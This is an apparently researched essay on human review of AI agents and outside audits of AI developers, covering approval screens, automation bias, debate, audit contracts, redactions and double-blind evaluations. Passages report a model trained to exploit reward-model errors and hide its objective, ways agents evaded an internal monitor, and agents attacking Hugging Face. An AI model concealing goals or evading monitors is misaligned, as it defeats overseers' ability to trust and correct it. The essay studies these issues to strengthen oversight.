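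Approvals are also a poor guide to what users want. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. If an assistant learns from these approvals which actions to allow automatically, it could permanently allow actions that a user approved only because they were tired.

Showing people fewer approval prompts doesn't necessarily make them review the remaining ones more carefully. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the user's request, such as reading bank transactions to help with a trip budget. One group decided whether to allow each action. For the second group, an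 AI model let eight actions through and referred the other ten to the participants, including all seven that went beyond the request. The third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

| Design | Prompts per person | Excessive actions approved when the user was asked | Excessive actions blocked overall |
|---|---|---|---|
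| Ask about everything | 18.0 | 40.3% | 59.6% |
| AI model decides what to refer | 10.0 | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| User sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 66.8% | 39.6% |

People who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later, and they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Part of the reason may be that the most cautious people chose "never" and didn't see those prompts. But this can't explain much of the difference for spending, where 31 of 35 people chose "ask" and 61% of those 31 approved an unrequested $25 airport lounge pass, compared with 32% of the people who decided on every action. Setting rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, though Yan didn't test this.

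The experiment lasted about 11 minutes and involved no real money or messages. Yan recruited extra people for only the group that set rules, so the comparison isn't fully randomised. People in all three groups, including the one that let most of the excessive actions through, reported feeling in control.

### Time, warnings and confidence

In Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues' *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people with at least basic programming skills worked with a coding agent that sometimes produced code that passed the automatic checks but broke one of the task's requirements. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, yet they fixed the defect in just 28 of 71 cases.

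Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Repairing a defect itself takes time, so we can't conclude that five more minutes would have led them to fix the others. Participants could also work at their own pace, so researchers would have to assign different time limits at random to find out how much a deadline matters.

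People's confidence ratings were little help in identifying the cases where they had missed a defect. In 34 of 43 missed cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative. People who caught one hidden defect and missed another rated their thoroughness 0.93 points higher on average for the one they caught.

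A visible failure may make people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. People caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the defective task came right after a task whose checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group contained only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the drop is real, an occasional training exercise won't keep reviewers alert for long.

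### Whether the AI's opinion comes first

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence points against it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists breast scans, each with a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

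The comparison is between correct and wrong suggestions, with no baseline of people working without advice. Part of the gap is therefore due to correct suggestions helping. But even experts often followed wrong suggestions on a task they did professionally.

One remedy is to have people decide before they see the AI's suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two other ways of prompting thought, such as making people wait for the advice. In an experiment with 199 people on choosing healthier ingredients for meals, the three methods, taken together, reduced acceptance of wrong AI advice compared with showing the advice and an explanation. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most. A company that chooses its review screen by user satisfaction could therefore choose the one that encourages the most misplaced trust.

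Explanations can increase over-reliance on AI unless they make its conclusion easier to check, according to Hossain and colleagues' summary of earlier experiments. A link to the relevant log entry makes checking easier, but a fluent paragraph about why an action is safe may only make the action more appealing.

Release reviewers, such as board members, could also read the test results and write down a provisional verdict before reading the executive summary. Whoever selected the results would still influence that verdict.

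### Help that finds more errors

AI can also help reviewers by pointing out possible errors for them to check. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) trained an OpenAI model to criticise computer code. The model caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, but it also reported some that did not exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer false ones.

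This arrangement suits human reviewers because checking a specific objection takes less work than checking a whole program. A reviewer can test the objection that line 40 fails on an empty list, but a verdict of "safe" gives them nothing specific to test. A wrong objection wastes the reviewer's time, which is less serious than the dangerous action that a wrong reassurance can let through.

In a *debate*, two AI models argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked human judges questions about stories that only the debaters could read. The judges answered correctly 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. The debaters could quote the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine, so the judges could trust that quoted evidence without reading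 the whole story.

The debate format seems to matter. In an earlier experiment, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish et al., 2022), people wrote one round of arguments for the competing answers, and these did not improve the judges' accuracy. Khan's debaters had more rounds to answer each other, but they were also models instead of people, so the two studies can't show which difference explains the different results. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) found that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after hearing two opposing AI advisers than after hearing one.

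In all these studies, researchers chose the questions and the sources, and they knew the right answers. In a real safety review, the developer may choose the debaters and give both the same incomplete report, so neither can reveal what is missing. A reviewer who could choose the critic and give it access to the original logs would be in a stronger position. Release decisions also often depend on how much risk is acceptable, which quotations cannot settle.

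### A poor review screen and a better one

Suppose a clinic's manager tells an agent: "Delete the test appointments from before June. Never touch real patients' records." The agent writes a script and asks for permission to run it. The script would delete 412 appointments, nine of which belong to real patients.

| Part of the screen | Poor version | Better version | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
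| Instruction | Missing | The manager's exact words | The manager can compare the action with the request instead of relying on memory |
| Action | "Run python3 cleanup.py" | "Delete 412 appointments", with a list | The command's name doesn't reveal its effect |
| Consequence | The agent's message: "Cleanup is ready" | "Nine of these appointments belong to real patients", with links | The statement comes from the records, because agents' reports leave out most of what they did |
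| Checks | A green tick | "Three checks passed. None looked for real patients." | Many people in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues missed defects in code that had passed its checks |
| Recovery | Missing | "No backup exists, so you can't undo this" | *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends showing whether an action is reversible |
| AI opinion | "AI reviewer: safe", at the top | A critic's objections, after the manager gives a first answer | Early advice can replace the manager's own judgment |
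| Default | The script runs after 60 seconds | Nothing runs until the manager approves it | Silence may only mean that the manager is busy |
| Buttons | A large "Approve all today" and a small "Refuse" | "Approve once", "Refuse" and "Make a backup first", all the same size | The manager doesn't have to give up later reviews to finish this one |

The clinic should reserve this screen for actions that could do serious harm. The median time per request on the most organised screen in the invoice study was 33 seconds. At that rate, 200 requests would take nearly two hours, while ten would take five and a half minutes. A classifier or a restricted workspace could handle the other actions, with someone regularly checking a random sample of what it let through.

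The clinic can test the screen with simulated requests that never touch real records. The test should mix forbidden actions with permitted ones and count mistakes on both, since a screen that made the manager refuse everything would stop every dangerous action but also block permitted ones, such as removing test appointments from the calendar.

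## Arranging an outside audit: access, choice of auditor and the right to publish

A clinic can redesign its own approval screen, but an outside auditor has access only to the models, records and staff that the developer agrees to provide. In the autumn of 2026, several auditors published the main terms of their agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, so outsiders can now see what each side controls. Under bad terms, a careful, honest auditor can still reach the wrong conclusion, or reach the right one and be unable to publish the reasons.

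### Who picks the auditor, and who pays

The best evidence on choosing and paying auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting plants had to commission a yearly environmental audit and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) compared this system with an alternative at 473 plants over two years. For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditor at random and paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent teams then remeasured some of the chimneys the auditors had measured, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

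Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles. Independent measurements showed that 59% did, and a suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as legal when it wasn't. The plants also polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average.

Some simple arithmetic shows why the changes might work. An auditor who cares only about money gains from a flattering report if

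p × V > c × F

Here p is the added chance of losing the client after an honest report, V is the value of that client's future business, c is the chance that someone re-checks the work, and F is what the auditor loses if caught. Suppose V is $300,000 and an honest report raises the chance of losing it by 50 percentage points. Honesty then costs the auditor $150,000 on average. If one report in 20 is re-checked and being caught costs $1 million, flattery costs only $50,000 on average, so it pays. Random assignment reduces p to zero, because the client no longer decides whether to rehire the auditor. Re-checking one report in five raises the expected cost of flattery to $200,000. The Gujarat experiment introduced all the changes together, so it can't show which of them had the largest effect.

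AI developers still choose their own auditors. OpenAI picked the four organisations in its first round of outside assessments, and Transluce can send only staff whom OpenAI approves. OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are reasonable grounds, but the power to reject people also lets a company avoid those it finds difficult.

Auditors are funded in different ways. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and desks. METR, which evaluates both OpenAI and Anthropic, reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in a company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Yet Anthropic pays its first embedded evaluator, Accenture's AI arm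 Faculty. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's announcement had conceded that such work shouldn't be funded this way.

Goodfire is another of OpenAI's four assessors, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He notes that Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion.

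Refusing a fee removes only part of the pressure on an evaluator, because it also needs access. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the six-week pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but they haven't finalised the details. Transluce could therefore lose future access if the two fall out, even though it takes no fee. In the formula, V is then the value of that access.

The Gujarat remedy would be hard to copy in full. A regulator can't assign auditors at random when only a handful of organisations can do the work. Re-checks are also harder for AI than for chimneys, where a second team can measure the same smoke. A second AI auditor could repeat a test on the same model and compare the scores, but it can't directly measure whether "the risk is low".

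### Which model and which records

Until recently, outside testers often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late and too narrow. A model may do harm inside the company long before release, for example by interfering with the training of its successor. The risk also depends on things that testing the model cannot reveal, such as whether the company monitors every place the model runs. Apollo cites a 2026 case in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, much earlier in development than a final test would have taken place.

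Apollo does this kind of work and wants to do more, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But a separate test supports the point about monitoring. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 2026) describes how one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks with deep access to the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid it. They also learned that the system didn't cover reinforcement learning runs when testing began, which they could not have discovered by questioning a finished model.

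Marks and colleagues (2025) tried to compare levels of access directly in an experiment at Anthropic, reported in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit supposed errors in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and to conceal why it did so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and did not find the objective.

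This result is consistent with access mattering, but four teams can't prove much. If access had made no difference and the teams had been equally good, there would still have been a one-in-four chance that the single failure fell on the team with the least access. Three successes in three attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 29% to 100%. The fourth team may have been unlucky, or its members may have been less skilled.

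In a later study, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a similar model from Meta's Llama 3.3 and had an AI interrogate it. The interrogator could get the model to reveal its objective before it was trained in concealment. After that training, the model almost never confessed, even when the interrogator already knew the objective. Two indirect methods, one of which was asking the model to write the user's side of the conversation, had exposed the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts on the original model, but they failed here too.

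The researchers then looked inside the model and found a feature that became active when the model exploited a bias, for instance by recommending a film for no reason. They knew what to look for, and they say they don't know whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't. Still, the replication is better evidence than the four teams' results that conversation alone can fail to reveal what a model was trained to hide, though it doesn't measure how often real training produces such a model.

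Auditors can now get deeper access, but the developer still sets the limits. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including intermediate versions of the model and the monitoring records. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, METR sets its own priorities only within that run, so the audit is unlikely to find anything worse that happened in a smaller one. Transluce will see a handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected internal tests and many transcripts. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which discourages refusals because readers will wonder about the reason.

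Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". Transluce says its access isn't comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's team may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

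Von Arx cares about interviews because employees tell auditors what they have missed. Auditors can request a document only if they know or suspect it exists. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors may ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

### How long, and who watches

Time limits what an auditor can find, even with generous access. Suppose a model misbehaves in one of every 1,000 transcripts. An auditor who reads 500 random transcripts has a 39% chance of seeing at least one case, and would have to read about 3,000 for a 95% chance. At five minutes each, 3,000 transcripts take 250 hours, slightly more than one person works in six weeks. Transluce has several people and can use some of its own software to search, but its six weeks start in early December and include the end-of-year holidays. Apollo's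 four months give it more time to follow up a surprising result.

Developers also want to watch the auditors, who they fear could carry secrets to a rival. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that the measures under discussion in October included having company employees observe the visiting teams and banning evaluators from working inside two laboratories at the same time.

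Laboratories have some reason to fear that an outside auditor will leak their secrets. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. But having a company observer sit in on interviews, or barring the auditor from working for competitors, could affect the findings. An engineer may be less willing to admit a mistake in front of the observer. An auditor confined to one laboratory can't compare its practices with a competitor's, and has fewer alternatives if the relationship goes wrong. A waiting period between clients would protect secrets, though some staff time would be lost. OpenAI's published protocols include such "cool off periods".

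### Who approves the report

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". But on October 13, Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people, that both companies had sought significant control in talks over what evaluators could publish.

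The companies said they were concerned about trade secrets. A third person told Reuters that the information a laboratory most wants to protect can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. This overlap is the main difficulty, and it would exist even if everyone acted in good faith. For example, knowing how much computing power went into a model is useful to a competitor and also to someone estimating how fast its abilities are growing.

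*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least October 5, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by October 8. Anthropic told Reuters that the account didn't fit all of its work. It said that evaluators it already knew decided their own methods, findings and publications, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed confidential details, and that evaluators could disclose that it had made large cuts.

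Stan also mentions a contract, seen by Reuters, under which evaluators could publish confidential details without the company's consent. The agreements that followed are less generous:

| Audit | What the auditor may publish | What the developer may hold back |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Its conclusions, whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether any finding depended heavily on it | Any non-public information |
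| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Two reports, including the questions it couldn't assess and the effect of any redactions | Confidential information, though not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Its report on released models, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions | Non-public information, and all results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

In each case, the auditor writes the conclusions and the developer controls some of the evidence. How well that works depends on how much the developer removes. The first big test was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the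 cuts to remove information that could help other developers move faster.

METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. An outside expert might have read it differently but can't see it, so readers have to decide whether to trust METR's interpretation.

The arrangement did let METR disagree in public. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. A developer with full control of the text could have removed the second point.

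Redactions can mislead even if the developer has a good reason for each one. Suppose an auditor has ten pieces of evidence, six worrying and four reassuring, and the developer redacts five of the worrying ones because they involve trade secrets. The public version then contains one worrying item and four reassuring ones. If readers learn only that the developer removed important evidence, they know to be careful, but not whether the missing evidence was worrying or reassuring. An auditor should therefore try to get the right to say which way the missing evidence pointed, and how strongly. METR did something close to this by publishing a table that described the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

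An auditor that has seen the full text can also judge the redactions. In its review of a risk report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) assessed the general scope of the redactions and whether it agreed with Anthropic's public reasons for them. An earlier review is a weaker precedent because METR asked Anthropic to confirm several assumptions behind its assessment but could not publish the answers.

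Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has an unusual rule that Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means. This would apply, for example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor was off for a week. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also means that when an employee gives a warning, the public may learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

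The most serious restriction in the table is probably the one on Transluce. Its staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and such models can be more capable than the public ones. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people outside the company's management will see them. The public report will cover only released models. If the internal model is much more deceptive than those, the public report could be accurate and still not reveal it.

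*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix a problem before publication. A delay protects the public when criminals could exploit the flaw, but when the problem is a management failure, such as a gap in monitoring, it mainly allows the company to announce the remedy together with the fault. A fixed limit on the delay in the contract would let the auditor publish even if the repair took longer.

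### When a government decides who gets access

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had typically tested new models before their release. On September 9, 2026, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model.

Two weeks later, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) summarised a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share their new models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, with the institute until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official said this was the policy for every new frontier model and that one reason was that "they're American companies". Neither company had confirmed the request when the article appeared.

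All three models had gone on sale on September 22, before the reports came out. If the institute received the models only after they went on sale, it could still have found problems but could no longer have influenced the release. Outsiders also could not judge whether the American review was an adequate substitute, because the administration had declined to publish the security framework behind it. Organisations on both the left and the right wrote to ask for the framework to be published.

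The institute kept some access. Its December report, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, includes a test of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9. It is unclear whether the September request was a temporary delay or the terms changed in between. Either way, a public body that depends on voluntary access can lose it for reasons unrelated to the quality of its tests.

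### What companies must do, and what they advise

The most immediate commitment in the United States is a political accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed with the White House in September 2026. The accord set no dates, but according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the companies have since agreed that by December 31 each will hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies also aim for an independent board committee to have met by then to review compliance.

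These commitments remain voluntary and set no deadline for completing an audit. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with a firm of its choice. The White House's list of the commitments does not specify what the auditor may see, how long it has or whether the results will be published. The autumn's negotiations centred on these terms.

Illinois has gone further. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), a law signed that month requires large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028 and is the first state law of its kind. Morrison Foerster is a law firm, and firms that advise on compliance or carry out audits gain business when companies take such duties seriously. Their summaries of dates and requirements can be useful, but their claims about how urgently a company needs help deserve more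 scepticism. The yearly requirement means developers cannot go without an audit, but if they still choose and pay the auditor, the law will reproduce the flaw in the Gujarat system.

The industry's own guidance is more cautious about access. The Frontier Model Forum, a body whose members are leading AI developers, describes three uses of outside assessors in its 2025 guide:

- *Confirmation* means checking the developer's own work. An assessor might repeat a test, or ask whether a quiz about pathogens measures the ability to make a weapon or only a knowledge of microbiology.
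- *Robustness* means testing the same safety claim with methods that the assessor chooses.
- *Supplementation* means adding expertise that the developer lacks, such as a biologist who helps to design an internal test.

A developer could describe all three as third-party assessment, but they support different claims. An assessor who confirms a test may show that the developer ran it correctly without asking whether another test would have been better. Someone brought in to supplement the staff helps produce the evidence, so they shouldn't later count as its independent auditor. A reader who sees that "external experts were involved" should find out which of these jobs they did.

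The guide states the limits of each method. For instance, a document review shows how a safeguard should work, which may differ from how it works under stress. The guide covers auditors' financial independence from the developer in much less detail. It leaves funding models and rules for sharing findings to future work, and doesn't propose a right to publish.

The Forum recommends giving assessors relevant documents, test results and sometimes controlled use of the model, but "only the minimum information necessary". In October 2026, Anthropic wanted to go further and close the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and what the company understands.

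Giving an auditor only the minimum access is a sensible way to protect secrets when everyone knows what the auditor needs, but it works badly when the auditor is looking for something unexpected. In Anthropic's auditing game, the team that failed had only prompts and answers to work with. A developer that believed its model was normal could have decided that no team needed more. An auditor can deal with this by agreeing on a procedure instead of a fixed list. Under that procedure, the auditor starts with limited access, asks for more as questions arise, gets an answer within a set number of days, and can publish each refusal. Transluce's agreement already contains most of this, though OpenAI still decides each request.

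## Giving evaluators control of the environment

Even under a good contract, the developer may choose what an auditor reads, on which machines and in what order. Evaluators can make several of these choices themselves. Some changes require only effort from the evaluator, while others require special hardware, on-site access at the company or a different way of paying for audits.

### Measures any evaluator can take

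The easiest step is to write down what a test is for before running it. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for outside evaluators. It covers ability tests graded by software, usually with another AI model, but much of its advice also applies to human judgments. The guide recommends that evaluators define exactly what they are measuring, read some of the test items themselves, keep questions or answers private, and score every model by the same rules. It also recommends recording each change they make to the test along the way, the reason for it and its effect on the results. When an AI model does the grading, evaluators should compare its grades with people's on a representative sample.

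An evaluator can also publish the plan in advance, including the result that would count as worrying, so that neither side can pick the criterion after seeing the score. But a public plan gives the developer time to prepare. To avoid this, the evaluator can publish only a *hash* of the plan, a short code computed from the file. Changing one word of the plan changes the code, and nobody can reconstruct a long document from its code. After the test, the evaluator releases the plan, and anyone can check that it produces the same code.

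Evaluators can also be the ones who choose which records to read. Suppose a developer has 10,000 transcripts of its model at work, 100 of which contain misbehaviour, and its monitor has flagged 60 of those. An evaluator who reads only flagged transcripts will never see the other 40. An evaluator who instead draws 500 at random from all 10,000 has an 87% chance of including at least one of the 40. The evaluator needs a complete numbered list to draw from, and the developer still controls whether the list is complete. The evaluator can partly check this by comparing the list's length with an independent total, such as the number of runs in the computing bills.

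Once the evaluator has the files, it can open them in its own viewer, in random order and without the developer's risk scores beside them. Free software already handles much of the remaining work. The network's guide mentions Inspect and Moonshot, which include many public tests, and METR (2026) has released Hawk, a platform for running evaluations on a very large scale. The main costs are computing and staff who can run the software.

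Raw records matter because an accurate summary can still leave the wrong impression. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up the company's work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Someone who read only that sentence could have imagined a factor of 1.3. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public wording with the private report that METR read, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

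The way a developer collected its evidence can matter as much as the figures. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and judged that it didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a survey about the use of Anthropic's models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such surveys. An evaluator who received only the survey's headline result could not have made most of these objections.

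None of this helps with matters the developer has declared off limits. In the summer of 2026, three investigators spent six days at OpenAI to find out how its agents came to attack Hugging Face. They used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct the agents' message board. According to the newsletter *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose during training.

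### Testing a model without showing its owner the questions

An evaluator with private questions usually has to send them to the developer's servers as readable text. The developer might then train later models on them, deliberately or by accident. The evaluator could avoid this by running its own copy of the model, but developers rarely share their models, which are their most valuable asset. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that most earlier research on this problem tried to protect developers' secrets and overlooked those of evaluators.

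*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that protects both. The technical report, released in August, comes from Google, the software non-profit OpenMined, the benchmark organisation MLCommons, Singapore's AI Safety Institute and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that works on auditing.

The method runs the test in a *secure enclave*, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory with a temporary key, so even the machine's owner can't read it. Before sending anything in, each side asks for a *hardware attestation*, a report that lists hashes of the software the enclave has loaded and is signed with a key built into the chip. If the hashes match those of the software both sides agreed on, nobody has swapped in another program.

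Encryption alone doesn't stop a program inside the enclave from copying the questions out, so each side wants to read the other's code. But the code that runs the model contains trade secrets, and the grading code might give away the test. The method lets either side black out parts of its code as long as those parts call only functions on an approved list. For example, the hidden parts may add two tables of numbers but may not send data over a network. Software checks this, so an evaluator can approve code without seeing all of it.

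The full procedure has seven steps:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree to run a test. The developer prepares the model and the code that runs it, and the evaluator prepares the questions and grading code.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. This party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
3. Both ask the enclave for an attestation and check it.
4. If their programs have to fit closely together, they exchange dummy versions to practise on.
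5. Each uploads its real material and code, with any permitted redactions.
6. Each reviews the other's code, sees confirmation that the hidden parts use only approved functions, and approves or refuses.
7. If both approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whoever they agreed should have them.

AVERI used the method to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, on questions from the reserve set of AILuminate, MLCommons' safety benchmark. No model had processed these questions before, which covered topics such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers. Singapore's institute ran a separate test with its own questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that a 2024 trial with Anthropic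 and the UK's institute had used a public model and public questions, so neither side had anything confidential to protect.

Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, write on Google's behalf that the company "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical report qualifies this claim. Gemini relies on some unpublished Google functions, and replacing them would have taken too much engineering, so the partners could not inspect or restrict all of the code. AVERI knew and accepted this. Outsiders also can't rebuild an exact copy of the enclave's operating system to confirm its hash, because Google builds the system with private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

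The design assumes that the company renting out the computer won't conspire with the chipmaker against the people using it. In the pilot, that company was Google, which also owned the model under test and vouched for the software. This weakens the guarantee, because AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent, though there is no sign that Google read the questions. Running the test on another company's cloud, with an independent service to check the attestation, would separate these roles.

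Even then, two other problems would remain. First, an attestation doesn't by itself show that the tested model is the one customers use, which matters after the Llama 4 episode. An evaluator could send some harmless prompts to both versions and compare the answers. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues) proposes using similar hardware to let users verify that the model they are using complies with the audit. Second, the model has to read the questions, so it can still recognise that someone is testing it.

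The pilot gave AVERI control of the questions and the grading, but Google still chose which model to offer and supplied the computers. The public learned how the method works but not how safe the model is, because AVERI gave its findings to Google in a confidential report and the partners published no score. Trask and colleagues say that encryption adds less than 5% to the computing required, citing measurements by the chipmaker Nvidia, and that most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review. The largest models will need many linked enclaves, which the partners have yet to try.

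### How much an auditor takes on trust

A double-blind test can protect its questions well but still reveal little about the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit justifies. The levels differ in what the auditor can see and how much the conclusions depend on the company's honesty.

| Level | What the auditor examines | What the auditor takes on trust | Status in January 2026 |
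|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Much of the information the company provides | The best existing practice; recommended for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and risks across the company | Fewer of the company's statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Less again | Not yet feasible |
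| AAL-4 | The same range, with checks that would expose a dishonest company | Nothing that could hide a serious deception | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a company claims that its monitor covers every training run. At the first level, an auditor might test the monitor on a list of runs the company supplies. At the second, the auditor might compare the list with internal records and interview the engineers. At the fourth, the auditor would need to be able to find a run the company had deliberately kept off every list. A clean report at the first level is therefore useful if the company is honest, but it does little to show that the company is honest.

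Even the first level requires more access than many outside evaluators have had. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) notes that external assessors could usually see only a model's inputs and outputs.

Higher levels cost more and expose more secrets, so Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive documents only to a few auditors on site. They also want auditors to choose their own measures instead of only checking the company's, and to state when a finding expires, since a change to the model can outdate it within days. The company would keep the right to correct factual errors. Several of the 48 authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments and would gain from demand for them, but this doesn't make the scale less useful to someone reading an audit.

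### Conditions for working inside a company

After the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised employee-like access in September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum, an association whose members include METR and AVERI, replied within days with an open letter that more than 100 people signed, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has five parts:

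| Condition | What evaluators would gain | What the company would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Full editorial control; no ownership by the company, no other major business with it, and no payment that depends on the findings | The choice of evaluator, and the option of paying a fixed fee |
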